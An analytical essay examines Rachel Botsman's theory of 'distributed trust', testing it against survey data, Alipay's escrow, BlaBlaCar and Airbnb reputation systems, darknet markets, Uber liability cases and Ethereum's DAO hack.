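# Rachel Botsman's "Who Can You Trust?" and the theory of distributed trust

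## What does the book claim about how trust has changed?

Rachel Botsman's *Who Can You Trust?* is a 2017 popular non-fiction book about how people come to rely on companies, machines and each other. Botsman argues that people once trusted neighbours they knew, then trusted institutions, and now increasingly trust strangers they meet through technology. She calls this newest kind of trust "distributed trust".

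Botsman is a writer and speaker who has taught MBA courses on trust and on the sharing economy at Oxford's Saïd Business School. She became interested in trust through her first book, *What's Mine Is Yours* (2010), which she co-wrote. It describes how people use technology to share or rent out idle things such as spare rooms, cars and power drills, which only works if strangers trust each other. Botsman recalled on Futures Podcast's *Trust Shift w/ Rachel Botsman* that her editor advised her not to open that book with Airbnb, the home-rental site, saying the company would be out of business by the time the book was published.

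Botsman (2015) sketched the theory in *The Changing Rules of Trust in the Digital Age*, a short essay for the blog of the Drucker Forum, a management conference. The essay begins with towels she had left on the floor of a Florida hotel bathroom. She realised she would never do that in an Airbnb, because the host would rate her. From this she drew a contrast between "institutional trust", which is hierarchical and centralised, and "peer trust", which is personal and works from the bottom up. In the book she kept the contrast, renamed peer trust "distributed trust", widened it to include machines and added an earlier era before both.

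Botsman defines trust as "a confident relationship with the unknown". In a TED talk that DailyGood transcribed as *A World Where We Trust Strangers*, she said that most of the hundreds of existing definitions come down to estimating how likely things are to go right, which she finds too rational. She pictures a person in a familiar situation facing an unfamiliar one, such as a new restaurant or a self-driving car. In this picture, risk is the gap between the two, and trust is the bridge over it. Her definition applies whether or not the other side deserves the confidence, so a fraud victim, on the day of the fraud, trusts just as much as a satisfied customer. Whether the confidence is deserved is a separate question of trustworthiness.

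Botsman's theory grew out of the question of why people tell pollsters that they distrust bankers and politicians but then get into a stranger's car. She allows that people don't always tell the truth in surveys, but she suspects that something deeper is going on. A simpler explanation is that people trust drivers and bankers to do different jobs. A passenger trusts a driver to get her to the station, while a saver trusts a banker not to gamble with her money. Botsman herself told Futures Podcast that trust is "highly contextual". Someone can distrust bankers and trust drivers without having shifted trust from one to the other, so the contrast is a good reason to look for a shift but doesn't prove that one happened.

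### Three eras of trust

In the first era, trust was local. People lived in small communities and trusted each other because they knew each other. In the second, trust became institutional. Contracts, courts and corporate brands allowed strangers to do business, which let commerce spread beyond the village and, Botsman argues, laid the foundation for industrial society. The third era, which she describes as still in its infancy, is one of distributed trust. Trust that used to flow upwards to regulators and experts now flows sideways through platforms, networks and code. Her first chapter runs from the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century to the Chinese company Alibaba.

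The third category is very broad. Botsman includes the Uber passenger who rates a driver, the customer who buys drugs from a well-reviewed dealer on the darknet, the holder of bitcoin (a currency whose transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep under common rules), and the patient who accepts a diagnosis from a bot. The people and systems being trusted, from babysitters to diagnostic programs, have little in common except that they are not institutions such as banks or government ministries.

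Botsman qualifies her three-part scheme by saying that older kinds of trust can survive a shift, with the new kind merely becoming "more dominant". Her example is a farming community that still settles some matters by old acquaintance but takes more and more of them to the new town court. This qualification is sensible, and it answers the objection that people still use banks. It also makes the theory harder to test, because Botsman doesn't say whether dominance should be measured by transactions, money, the weight people give to a source when they decide, or something else.

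### Is trust like energy?

Botsman connects the eras with a conjecture, which she phrases in the book as a question: what if trust, like energy, cannot be destroyed and only changes form? In interviews she states it as a claim. She said in Sydney Business Insights' *The trust shift* that trust is leaving many institutions, but that it "doesn't dissipate" and flows to someone or something else. She still held this view in 2025, when she said in TED's *How to trust in times of uncertainty (w/ Rachel Botsman)*: "I don't think we trust less. I think we trust differently."

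The analogy between trust and the conservation of energy fails if taken literally. Physicists can measure heat and motion in the same unit, and in a closed system the total stays the same. There is no common unit for confidence in parliament and confidence in a driver, and no evident reason why the total amount of trust should stay fixed. Botsman's own introduction ends with a plea to understand how trust is "built, managed, lost and repaired", and something people can build and lose isn't conserved.

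A weaker reading is more useful because it can be tested. On this reading, people who lose faith in one source rely more on another. Researchers could follow the same people for several years and see whether those who lost confidence in banks or governments were the ones who took up platforms, and whether the loss came first. They could compare countries in the same way. The claim would be weaker if trust in institutions and trust in platforms rose or fell together, or if people booked Airbnb rooms because they were cheap, whatever they thought of the government.

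Botsman offers neither kind of evidence in her introduction. She sets falling poll numbers beside the valuations of new companies, with Airbnb at $31 billion and Uber at $68 billion, but these are just two trends in the same decade. Valuations reflect what investors expect a company to earn, which depends on price and convenience as well as trust. Botsman recognizes this. She described Amazon to Sydney Business Insights as a case where "convenience trumps trust" and customers confuse the two.

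### Alibaba and the trust leap

Botsman uses the term "trust leap" for the moment when people take the risk of doing something in a new way. Later chapters describe a "trust stack" of three layers that the user must accept: the idea, the platform and the other person. Her early example of a trust leap is Alibaba, which Jack Ma founded when fewer than one in a hundred Chinese people had an internet connection. According to getAbstract's summary, people in China then mainly trusted family and long-standing colleagues, within networks of mutual obligation called *guanxi*. Ma needed them to buy from people outside those networks.

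Alibaba opened its shopping site Taobao in May 2003 and at first got telephone enquiries but few sales, according to TechNode (2018). Lizhi Liu, who studies Chinese e-commerce at Georgetown University, explains in China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu* that buyers and sellers both wanted to trade, but each was afraid to go first.

A made-up example shows why the fear was reasonable. Suppose a kettle sells for 100 yuan and costs the seller 70 to buy and post. If the buyer pays first, an honest seller makes 30 yuan, while a dishonest one who posts nothing makes 100. If the seller posts first, a dishonest buyer gets a free kettle. Each knows the other could gain by cheating, so neither goes first, and they miss a sale that would have benefited both. A Western shopper who was cheated could dispute the charge with her credit card company or, as a last resort, sue. In China, Liu told China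 Focus, fewer than 10 per cent of people used credit cards, and the authorities did little about counterfeits.

Taobao launched Alipay on 18 October 2003 to break the deadlock. It is a form of escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds the money:

1. The buyer pays Alipay, and the seller learns that the money is there.
2. The seller ships the goods.
3. The buyer opens the parcel and confirms that she is satisfied.
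4. Alipay pays the seller. If either side complains before this point, Alipay freezes the money while it looks into the dispute.

Neither the buyer nor the seller now takes a risk by going first. A seller who keeps the kettle no longer gets the 100 yuan, and the buyer has already handed over her money, so she can't take the kettle without paying.

The buyer may still fail to spot that the kettle is a fake, or may deny that it came. Alibaba needed more safeguards against these risks. getAbstract mentions TrustPass, a scheme for verifying sellers, along with rewards for honest vendors and expulsion for dishonest ones. Liu describes online "juries" of ordinary users who vote on disputes.

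By a standard Botsman uses elsewhere, it is doubtful that any of this amounts to trusting a stranger. She told Futures Podcast about a friend who praised the trust in her marriage but also read her husband's emails. Botsman called this transparency and said that people who need complete transparency have given up on trust. The buyer who releases her money only after she has opened the box is in a somewhat similar position. She needs little confidence in the seller, but she does need confidence in Alipay, which holds her money and settles disputes.

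That makes Alipay look a lot like an institution. Liu and Weingast (2018), in *Taobao, Federalism, and the Emergence of Law, Chinese Style*, argue that Taobao, with more than 400 million active traders, came to enforce contracts, settle disputes and prevent fraud where the Chinese state would not or could not. Liu later called this arrangement "institutional outsourcing". When Alipay began, only state-owned banks had authority to offer such payment services, and Ma promised his staff that he would be the one to go to prison. The state tolerated the business and legalised it eight years later. An intermediary with rules, a tribunal and a famous brand belongs in Botsman's second era. She presents Alipay as a prime example of the leap into the third, but it reads more naturally as the founding of a new private institution in a place that had few public ones.

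The case also fits poorly with the energy conjecture. On Liu's account, the courts had given Chinese shoppers little to rely on in 2003, so shoppers were not transferring confidence from the courts to Taobao. She also doesn't suggest that they began to trust their relatives less. Strangers began to trade with each other, which they had hardly done before, and the simplest description is that Alipay's users ended up with more trust than they began with.

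### What the surveys found

If trust has moved, it must have fallen in one place and risen in another. Botsman's evidence for the fall includes the 2008 financial crisis, a long list of scandals and the Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the company Edelman. The 2017 edition covered more than 30,000 people in 28 countries. Botsman reports that trust in government, business, the media and non-governmental organisations was at an all-time low, that the public distrusted the media in 82 per cent of the countries, and that the share of people in the UK who trusted the media had dropped from 36 to 24 per cent in a year.

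Edelman is a public relations firm that advises companies on their reputations, so executives who worry about trust are its customers. Edelman (2026) even includes a "playbook" for employers on addressing the problem the survey found. The samples are large and the firm publishes its questions, so the numbers are still useful, but its commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the headlines. "All-time" in 2017 meant seventeen years. The twelve-point fall in one year may also reflect the events of that year, which included the Brexit referendum, more than a long-term change. In the 2026 edition, the public distrusted the media in 13 of 28 countries, down from 82 per cent of countries in 2017, or about 23. The two lists of countries differ somewhat, but if trust had collapsed permanently, the 2026 count ought to be closer to the 2017 one.

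The University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025) summarises a study in which the political scientist Will Jennings and his co-authors pooled 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, conducted between 1958 and 2019. For worldwide trends, they used only 89 countries that had been democracies for most of the period. They estimate that between 1990 and 2019 trust in parliaments fell by about 8 percentage points and trust in governments by about 7, while trust in the civil service rose by about 5 points and trust in the police by about 12. Trust in the legal system showed no clear trend.

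The direction of these results is more certain than their size, since a second statistical method gave a fall of 18 points for parliaments. Trends also varied by country. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, rose in six, and showed no clear trend in most of the others.

This evidence supports about half of Botsman's premise. Citizens of many democracies did lose trust in the people they elect, and the figures for parliaments and governments show the drop after 2008 that she describes. But they did not lose trust in the state's other arms, including the courts, which are among the first things she names when she explains what carried trust in the institutional era. Jennings and his co-authors did not cover banks, companies, churches or the press, so her case about those depends on other evidence. They found a loss of faith in politicians, which is narrower than a loss of faith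 in institutions and gives people no obvious reason to rent a stranger's flat.

The other half of the claim, that trust in strangers rose, is wrong for young Americans. Arun Sundararajan, who wrote *The Sharing Economy*, cites the General Social Survey, a long-running American academic poll. In 1972, 40 per cent of people under 34 thought that most people were trustworthy. In 2014, only 21 per cent of those born after 1980, who were then about the same age, thought so. Because this generation still took to Airbnb, Sundararajan concludes that digital tools changed the way people build trust. His conclusion fits Botsman's account of the mechanism quite well, but the decline doesn't fit the energy conjecture. Gallup's polls, which Botsman had cited in her essay, showed American confidence in nearly all major institutions at a historic low in 2015. Trust in institutions and trust in people in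 general both fell, so total trust could have held steady only if trust in platforms rose enough to offset both losses.

The most recent figures come from Edelman, which surveyed 33,938 people in late 2025. It found that 70 per cent were hesitant (40) or unwilling (30) to trust someone who differs from them in values, sources of information, approach to social problems or background. The share was 90 per cent in Japan, 76 in the UK and 70 in the United States. Among respondents affected by the events of the past five years, 40 per cent said they trusted national government leaders less as a result and 24 per cent said more. For neighbours, family and friends, 29 per cent said more and 18 per cent less.

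So trust did move sideways here, as Botsman says, but it moved to people the respondents already knew. In her terms that is local trust, the oldest of the three kinds. Experts have also kept their standing, with 76 per cent of respondents trusting scientists and 73 per cent trusting teachers, compared with 64 per cent for both neighbours and fellow citizens. Edelman dates a shift "from Authorities to Peers" to 2005, three years before Lehman collapsed and before Airbnb or Uber existed. If that date is right, neither the crash nor the platforms can have started the shift.

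The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence against Botsman than it looks, because Edelman asked about people who are different from the respondent, and not all strangers are. Someone who books a seat through BlaBlaCar, a service for sharing long car journeys, may never have met the driver but still think he is much like her. The American question has a similar limit because it is about people in general, while a BlaBlaCar passenger is deciding whether to trust one driver, with a name, a photograph and reviews.

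## How do strangers come to trust each other on Airbnb, BlaBlaCar and darknet markets?

In *The three steps of building trust in new ideas and businesses*, an extract from the book, Botsman (2017) argues that people climb the "trust stack" in order, trusting first the idea, then the company behind it, and only then the other person. On this account, someone who books a seat in a stranger's car has to trust the idea of ride-sharing and the company before trusting the driver. Botsman says she has seen this pattern across hundreds of networks and marketplaces, though she offers cases rather than counts.

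In the TED talk that DailyGood transcribed, Botsman uses BlaBlaCar as her example. Its average ride was 320 kilometres, long enough that it matters who you travel with. Suppose Marie, a student in Lyon with little money, wants to visit a friend in Paris and has never used the service.

### Trusting the idea

Marie grew up being told never to get into a stranger's car. Botsman gives three conditions under which someone like her might become willing to do it.

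The "California Roll principle" is that people accept a strange thing more easily when it comes with familiar ones. Many Americans in the 1960s were wary of raw fish in seaweed, but took to sushi once restaurants offered a roll with cucumber, avocado and crab. Judd Antin, Airbnb's director of research, told Botsman that newcomers to the site tend to skip the explanations and search for their home town. A Londoner planning a trip to New York looks up London, sees a room for rent by the river, and understands what Airbnb is.

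Sharing a ride is also familiar to Marie, because people have always given lifts. Slee (2013), in *Some Obvious Things About Internet Reputation Systems*, points out that carpooling is decades old and that students used to find rides home on union noticeboards. Slee, a critic of the sharing economy, means to correct Botsman by arguing that part of what looks like new trust is an old habit that moved to a website, where it became easier to count. This familiarity does make Marie's leap of trust smaller. But a noticeboard serves one university, where the driver is probably somebody's classmate, so Marie still needs more trust to use BlaBlaCar.

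Botsman calls her next condition "what's in it for me". She takes it from the sociologist James Coleman, who held that people weigh what they would gain by trusting against what they would lose. Suppose the ride would save Marie 40 euros on the train fare, while a driver who fails to turn up would leave her 80 euros worse off. The ride is worth the risk if she thinks the chance that he turns up is above two-thirds. If the saving rises to 80 euros, a chance above one half is enough.

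The larger saving makes Marie more willing to book, but it gives her no reason to think better of the driver. So this condition better explains why people use a service than why they trust it. It also fits poorly with Botsman's complaint that other definitions reduce trust to a calculation of risk.

Botsman's own example of self-driving cars shows how much people's attitudes and behaviour can differ. In a 2016 survey by the American Automobile Association, three in four US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in one. Brian Lathrop, who worked on such cars at Volkswagen, told Botsman that most people get used to the car within a few miles, and that he worried about them nodding off.

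The last condition is the example of other people. Botsman thinks the most important examples are unlikely users, whom she calls "trust influencers". For TransferWise, a company that moves money between countries, these were British pensioners living in Spain. Bank fees took a noticeable share of their pensions, so they had a strong reason to try the service, and their example encouraged other customers. On this theory, an aunt who takes BlaBlaCar would impress Marie more than a classmate who tries every new app. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is the TransferWise founder's own account of his company's success.

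### Trusting the platform, then the driver

Marie now needs some confidence that BlaBlaCar will help if something goes wrong. *Entering the Trust Age* (Mazzella and Sundararajan, 2016) describes how the company built that confidence. Frédéric Mazzella founded BlaBlaCar and was its chief executive, and Sundararajan is the scholar who cited young Americans' falling trust.

BlaBlaCar took five years to reach its first million members, and it added safeguards as members asked for them. It showed names and photographs because people wanted to see who they would be travelling with. It verified phone numbers because a wrong one could mean a missed ride. Drivers asked for ratings so that they wouldn't have to prove themselves again to every passenger. An online booking system then let drivers see a passenger's profile before accepting, and let passengers pay in advance, which commits them to the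 trip.

Marie chooses a driver only after that. She can see his face, his ratings, whether he smokes or brings a dog, and how much he talks, on a scale from "Bla" to "BlaBlaBla". In a company survey, 73 per cent of passengers considered ratings highly important when choosing a companion, compared with 51 per cent of drivers. It makes sense that passengers care more, since the driver controls the car.

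Botsman says nobody reaches the top layer without going through the other two. The order is probably looser. Marie might book because a friend vouched for a particular driver, and later learn how the company works.

### Do members trust drivers more than colleagues?

The same survey, from mid-2015, is the main evidence that this process produces strong trust. In it, 18,289 BlaBlaCar members in 11 European countries rated their trust in different kinds of people from 0 to 5. Mazzella and Sundararajan counted a 4 or 5 as high trust.

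| Who the member was rating | Members with high trust |
|---|---|
| Family | 94% |
| Friends | 92% |
| BlaBlaCar member with a full profile | 88% |
| Person with the same profile on a generic platform | 67% |
| Colleague | 58% |
| Neighbour | 42% |
| Social media contact | 16% |

Mazzella and Sundararajan overstate their findings when they conclude that two ridesharers who have never met trust each other more than colleagues who share an office. Everyone in the sample already used BlaBlaCar, so the survey left out people who would never dare to use it and those who left after a bad ride. The question didn't specify what members were trusting the other person to do, and someone answering a BlaBlaCar survey is likely to think of a car journey. "Colleague" also includes unreliable people, while a full profile usually comes with good reviews. A fairer test would compare the driver with a colleague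 whom other people had recommended.

BlaBlaCar also had a stake in the answer. Möhlmann, another member of the research team, names the company's head of communications as a co-author alongside Mazzella in the summary *Who would you trust more*. Sundararajan declared no paid relationship with the firm.

Mazzella and Sundararajan compare the 67 per cent for a generic platform with an ordinary level of trust, which they set at 50 per cent, the average for colleagues and neighbours. They credit the 17-point difference to profiles and ratings, and the further 21 points for BlaBlaCar to its brand. The choice of baseline affects the first figure, which would be 9 points against colleagues alone and 25 against neighbours alone, but not the second. So on the company's own figures, a good deal of the trust in its drivers comes from its brand, and Botsman lists corporate brands among the supports of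 institutional trust.

Forty-eight per cent of the members also said ridesharing had made them more open to others. If they judged themselves correctly, trust on a platform can add to trust outside it.

Experiments give firmer evidence that profiles matter. For *Digital Identity*, Zloteanu, Harvey and colleagues (2018) built a mock accommodation site and showed 124 people ten hosts. Participants who saw only the room, its description and the host's photo chose to rent 6.6 of the ten rooms on average. Those who could uncover three more items, such as star ratings, guest reviews or identity checks, chose 8.05. Across their three studies, it didn't matter which three items people saw. The hosts were fictitious, so none was more trustworthy than another, and participants may have responded partly to how complete a profile looked.

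### Reputation and race on Airbnb

An Airbnb host trusts a stranger with their home. Guest and host can read each other's profiles beforehand and review each other afterwards. According to Möhlmann, insurance of up to a million dollars also supports this trust, as does a rule that hides both reviews until both sides have written theirs.

People tend to trust others who resemble them. In *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users*, Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues (2017) tested whether a good reputation can overcome this. They invited 100,000 American Airbnb users to play an investment game, and 8,906 signed up. Each player had 100 credits and saw five profiles, which the researchers had made up. The researchers tripled whatever a player invested in a profile, and the person behind it could supposedly return a share or keep everything. Players with more credits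 had a better chance of winning one of a hundred $100 prizes.

The profiles differed from the player in up to four traits: age, gender, marital status and home state. Among profiles with similar reputations, players invested less in those less like themselves. But when the researchers gave one of the least similar profiles a better rating or more reviews than the rest, players invested about 15 credits more in it than in a profile that matched them on all four traits. Reputation had the least effect on the most risk-averse players, the people a platform most needs to reassure.

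Abrahao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a million real requests to stay. Guests differed more from their hosts in age and gender when the hosts had better ratings and more reviews. One of the researchers worked at Airbnb. The team didn't test the effect of race, which they acknowledge could be larger.

The economist Benjamin Edelman, with Luca and Svirsky, tested whether Airbnb hosts discriminate by race in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017). In July 2015 they sent about 6,400 enquiries to hosts in five American cities from 20 new guest accounts, which had no photographs and differed only in name. Hosts said yes to about 50 per cent of guests with distinctively white names and 42 per cent of guests with distinctively African American ones. The gap appeared among both Black and white hosts, in cheap and expensive homes, and whether or not the host lived on the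 property. It disappeared among hosts who had recently had a Black guest. The researchers caution that the names may suggest class as well as race.

Some Airbnb hosts used guests' names as a reason to refuse them, which doesn't fit well with the theory that profiles create trust. Mazzella and Sundararajan write that a stranger "with a name and a face is simply more trusted". Edelman and colleagues contrast Airbnb with Expedia, where sellers in effect agree beforehand to take any customer.

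Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang then tested what difference a review would make in four experiments on Airbnb between 2016 and 2018, which they summarised for the Cato Institute. Without reviews, hosts accepted 47.9 per cent of guests with white-sounding names and 28.8 per cent of guests with African American-sounding names. With a single positive review, the figures were 56.2 and 58.1 per cent. A review that wasn't positive also closed the gap, and even a blank one reduced it. When guests only described themselves as neat and friendly, a gap of 12.8 points remained. Since a blank review gives no detail about the guest, hosts seem to be reassured by knowing that another host has already let her in.

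The hopeful and bleak results are compatible because a guest's reputation can outweigh prejudice once she has one, but a host must accept her before she can earn it. Airbnb acknowledges in its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* that guests perceived to be Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews than guests perceived to be white or Asian.

Airbnb has also measured how often guests of different perceived races get the room they ask for. Fortune (2022) reported that the company took a random sample of 750,000 requests from 2021 and judged race from first names and photographs. Guests perceived to be Black succeeded 91.4 per cent of the time, and guests perceived to be white 94.1 per cent. By 2023 the figures were 94.8 and 96.2 per cent, and Airbnb describes the gap as "nearly cut in half". The relative difference in failure rates fell less. Guests perceived to be Black were about 46 per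 cent more likely to miss out than guests perceived to be white in 2021, and still about 37 per cent more likely in 2023.

These gaps are smaller than the eight points in the 2015 experiment partly because they cover real guests, many of whom have reviews, and include Instant Book stays, which don't need the host's approval. Airbnb credits wider access to Instant Book for some of the improvement. This is a sensible remedy, but it takes the decision away from hosts rather than getting them to trust more people.

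Gorenflo, in *Rachel Botsman on How We've Stopped Trusting Institutions and Started Trusting Strangers*, criticized Botsman's TED talk, arguing that Airbnb's trust system hadn't prevented racism. More recently, Michelle (2026), in *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent*, reports that a Georgia woman is suing the company and a property owner, alleging discrimination because she is Black.

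### Do ratings keep drug dealers honest?

Trust is harder to establish on darknet markets, hidden websites where anonymous sellers offer mostly illegal goods. A buyer who pays and receives nothing can hardly go to the police. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie add in *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade* that she can't inspect the goods before paying.

Botsman argues that reputation makes even drug dealers attentive to their customers. The magazine Nautilus describes sellers who offer free samples, price-match guarantees and special deals every 20 April. One opium seller on the Evolution market promised buyers that their purchases would support local farmers in Guatemala rather than violent cartels.

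Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten studied a darknet drug market in *Order without Law* (2017). According to the Dutch research institute NSCR, they found that sellers with better rating histories charged higher prices and sold faster than sellers with a poor history or none. This gives dealers a financial reason to send what they promised. Highly rated sellers may also have had better goods, in which case the ratings don't explain the whole price difference. Botsman's point holds either way, because buyers were rewarding good service.

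NSCR goes further, concluding that the research casts doubt on whether traders need institutions around them at all. This overlooks the people who run the market, who commonly hold the buyer's payment in escrow, as Alipay does, and store the ratings. The buyer still depends on an intermediary, but an anonymous one.

Some operators have abused that position. In March 2015, Evolution's operators disappeared with the bitcoin their customers had left in escrow, a fraud known as an exit scam. Abacus, a large drug market, went offline in July 2025, and analysts at the tracing firm TRM Labs suspected an exit scam there too. Police also close markets. In June 2025, European forces took down Archetyp, which had run for about five years, a long time for a darknet market. Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, note that such markets rarely last more than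 a year and that each closure sends many users elsewhere.

Botsman's trust stack is useful here because it separates trust in the dealer from trust in the platform. When Evolution vanished, a dealer's customers lost their money even if his ratings were accurate. They had checked the dealer, but his ratings didn't cover the site's operators.

### Why almost everyone has five stars

Ratings help only if people report bad experiences, and mostly they don't. Botsman writes in *Have faith no more*, an article based on her fourth chapter, that "without negatives, positives are near worthless". She reports that only 2 per cent of eBay feedback is negative or neutral, and blames fear of retaliation and the old rule that people with nothing nice to say should say nothing.

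Slee cites an estimate that eBay buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 per cent of transactions. This is a share of sales, while the other figure is a share of feedback, but such a large difference suggests that most unhappy buyers kept quiet.

Slee also collected 190,129 ratings from BlaBlaCar. Of these, 187,971 were five stars, 2,152 were one star, and six were in between. Almost all the one-star ratings were for people who hadn't turned up. When a ride took place, driver and passenger nearly always gave each other five stars. Slee attributes this to retaliation and collusion. For example, a passenger who arrived late and ate something smelly may overlook a dirty car so that the driver will overlook the passenger's behaviour.

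Slee's conclusion that such a system fails to solve the problem of trust goes a little too far. A poor score stands out when everyone else has five stars, so Marie can spot a driver who may not turn up. Members may also behave well because they expect a rating, as Botsman does with her towels in an Airbnb. Some of the five-star ratings are probably deserved, but Marie can't tell which.

BlaBlaCar later hid each rating until the other person had left one, as Airbnb does. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) tested this rule in a large experiment on Airbnb. It reduced retaliation and lowered ratings somewhat, but they found no sign that it helped guests avoid poor listings. Hiding reviews also does little to make polite guests more candid, since a guest who has had breakfast with her host may not want to hurt his feelings, whenever he reads the review.

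Some sellers buy their reviews. Slee predicted in 2013 that a trade in testimonials would develop as reputations became valuable. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) documented such a trade in Facebook groups, where Amazon sellers recruited people to write fake reviews. The products' ratings and sales rose at first, then fell after the sellers stopped recruiting.

### What a good record can show

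Slee borrows a standard from the sociologist Diego Gambetta and his co-author Michael Bacharach. A sign of trustworthiness is useful if an honest person can show it easily and a cheat would find it too hard to imitate. Anyone can call themselves tidy, so hosts in the experiments by Cui and her co-authors were right to give that claim little weight. Fifty reviews from fifty completed journeys are much harder to fake.

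Even fifty honest reviews are better evidence about common events than about rare ones. If a driver does something dangerous on one ride in a hundred, he has about a 61 per cent chance (0.99^50) of completing fifty rides without incident. His record will therefore probably look the same as that of a driver who is never dangerous. From ratings, Marie can learn a lot about a driver's punctuality but very little about the risk that he will assault her.

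Reviewers can also report only what they can observe. A buyer of the Guatemalan opium knows whether the packet arrived but not what the farmer earned.

Finally, a track record shows how someone behaved while a bad review could still hurt him. A seller who ships promptly because he wants customers next month may stop once he plans to close the shop. Evolution's operators ran their darknet market for more than a year before they took their users' money.

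## Who is answerable when trust runs through platforms, blockchains and bots?

In January 2013 the British supermarket Tesco withdrew ten million hamburgers and other products because many of those it sold as beef contained horsemeat. Tesco complained that its supplier, the Silvercrest factory, had breached its trust, but also apologised in full and publicly accepted responsibility. Botsman explains that customers had trusted Tesco because the companies further down the supply chain were largely hidden from them. But she writes that with platforms such as Facebook, Amazon and Uber, the question of who people trust "still lacks a clear answer".

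Botsman's introduction also lists the horsemeat affair among the scandals that wore away trust in institutions. The affair can illustrate both lost trust and clear accountability, because Tesco let its customers down and they knew whom to blame.

Botsman's difficult case for platform accountability is Jason Dalton, an Uber driver who shot and killed six people in Kalamazoo, Michigan, in February 2016 and carried passengers between the shootings. Residents spoke as if Uber had sent him, saying they had never thought it would send them a serial killer, but Uber regarded its drivers as independent contractors. In remarks that the Nordic Business Forum published, Botsman said platforms should be "proactively accountable", by building safeguards against harm, and "reactively accountable", by helping people when harm occurs anyway.

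### What Uber owes its passengers

American courts have begun to settle who is answerable when trust runs through a platform. In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona awarded $8.5 million to Jaylynn Dean, who said her Uber driver had raped her during a ride in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury considered the driver an "apparent agent" of Uber. An apparent agent is someone a company leads its customers to believe is acting on its behalf, whatever his contract says. Dean's lawyer argued that Uber spends billions of dollars to make riders feel they are riding with Uber.

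On this reasoning, a company that invites trust in its brand must answer for the people who deliver the service, much as Tesco answered for Silvercrest. But the jury applied only the reactive half of Botsman's standard. According to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, the jury did not find Uber negligent or its app defective, and it awarded no punitive damages. Dean's lawyers had asked for $144 million.

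According to the ABA Journal, Uber's lawyers said the driver had passed several background checks and had five-star ratings. A passenger who looked him up would have found nothing to worry her. Ratings are weak evidence about rare events, which is a good reason to place some of the risk on the company.

The verdict doesn't bind the judges and juries in thousands of similar lawsuits. The New York Times' *Uber Found Liable in Rape by Driver* (2026) calls the case a bellwether, a test case that shows both sides how a jury responds to the arguments. Uber settled another bellwether just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

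A separate dispute concerned a 23-year-old woman who died after her Uber driver pulled over beside a California highway and a vehicle struck her. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026) reports that the arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it is only a technology platform and awarded her parents $40 million. Botsman's question is therefore being answered case by case, long after the harm.

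### How a blockchain replaces the bank

Blockchain designers hoped to do without a company in the middle. Suppose Ana pays Ben one bitcoin for a car, then tries to send the same coin to another account she owns. A bank would deduct the first payment from her balance and refuse the second. Bitcoin has no bank, so the computers that keep its record must agree on which payment counts.

Ana signs each payment with a secret code, and anyone can check that the signature is hers. This stops other people from spending her coin, but it doesn't stop Ana from signing two payments with the same coin. To put payments in order, some of the computers, known as miners, gather recent ones into a batch called a block. They race to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses. About every ten minutes one of them succeeds, publishes its block and earns some new bitcoin. The other computers check the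 block and reject it if it spends any coin twice. Once they have accepted a block containing Ana's payment to Ben, they refuse her second payment.

Each block also contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old block without redoing all the later ones. The computers accept whichever chain of blocks took the most work. To get her coin back, Ana would have to build a rival chain, starting before Ben's payment, and overtake the other miners.

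Her chance of success depends on how much of the network's computing power she controls. If her share is *q*, less than half, and she is *z* blocks behind, her chance of ever catching up is (*q*/(1 − *q*))^*z*. Suppose Ben waits about an hour before handing over the car, which puts Ana six blocks behind. With a tenth of the computing power, her chance is (1/9)^6, or about one in 530,000. With 45 per cent of the power, her chance is about 30 per cent. With more than half, she is certain to catch up eventually.

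So Ben doesn't have to trust Ana or any particular miner, but he does have to trust that no one person or group controls most of the computing power. Miners often join pools to make their income steadier, and in June 2014 one pool, GHash.io, briefly reached about half of bitcoin's total computing power. Ethereum, the other blockchain that Botsman discusses at length, replaced miners in 2022 with "validators", who put down its currency, ether, as a deposit. Its users similarly have to trust that no group controls too much of the deposited ether.

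### The DAO

Ethereum can run "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Botsman told Futures Podcast that these excite her more than cryptocurrencies do, because smart contracts could replace estate agents, betting agents and even lawyers. One of her examples is a contract that pays out on the result of Wimbledon.

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund made of smart contracts. Its investors would vote on which projects to support, and the code would pay out the money without managers. The fund raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. In June an attacker drained ether worth about $76 million.

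The flaw was that the code sent an investor the ether she was withdrawing before it reduced her balance. The attacker wrote a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as the ether arrived, before the balance had changed. A bank cashier would make the same mistake by handing over £100 each time a customer asked and updating the account only after the customer had finished.

The DAO's rules made the attacker wait 27 days before spending the ether. CoinDesk's *'Will ETH Survive?'* (2022) describes how Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor, and his old colleagues set up Skype groups to work out what had happened. Several also discussed countermeasures with the operators of exchanges, where people buy and sell ether. DuPont (2017), who studied The DAO's governance, observes that its supporters fell back on existing personal ties, "with nary a line of code in sight". In Botsman's terms,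 they were relying on local trust.

Motherboard described two remedies suggested by Buterin and others. Miners could install software that ignored any payment from the attacker's account, which would freeze the money. Or the whole community could adopt a new version of the record in which The DAO had its money back, a change known as a hard fork. Holders of ether favoured the hard fork in an informal vote weighted by how much each voter held, although the holders of most ether did not vote. In July 2016 most of the network adopted it. A minority refused and kept using the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the money was not returned.

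Botsman explains Buterin's role by saying that when things go wrong, people "call for the founder". He understood the system, the other developers knew him, and somebody had to propose a remedy before the 27 days ran out. But she overstates founders' power when she says that they can "go in and hack the system and change it". Buterin had to persuade miners and exchanges to install the new software, and some of them refused. Still, he was influential enough that a false rumour of his death in a car crash later sent the price of ether down.

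### Does code remove the need for trust?

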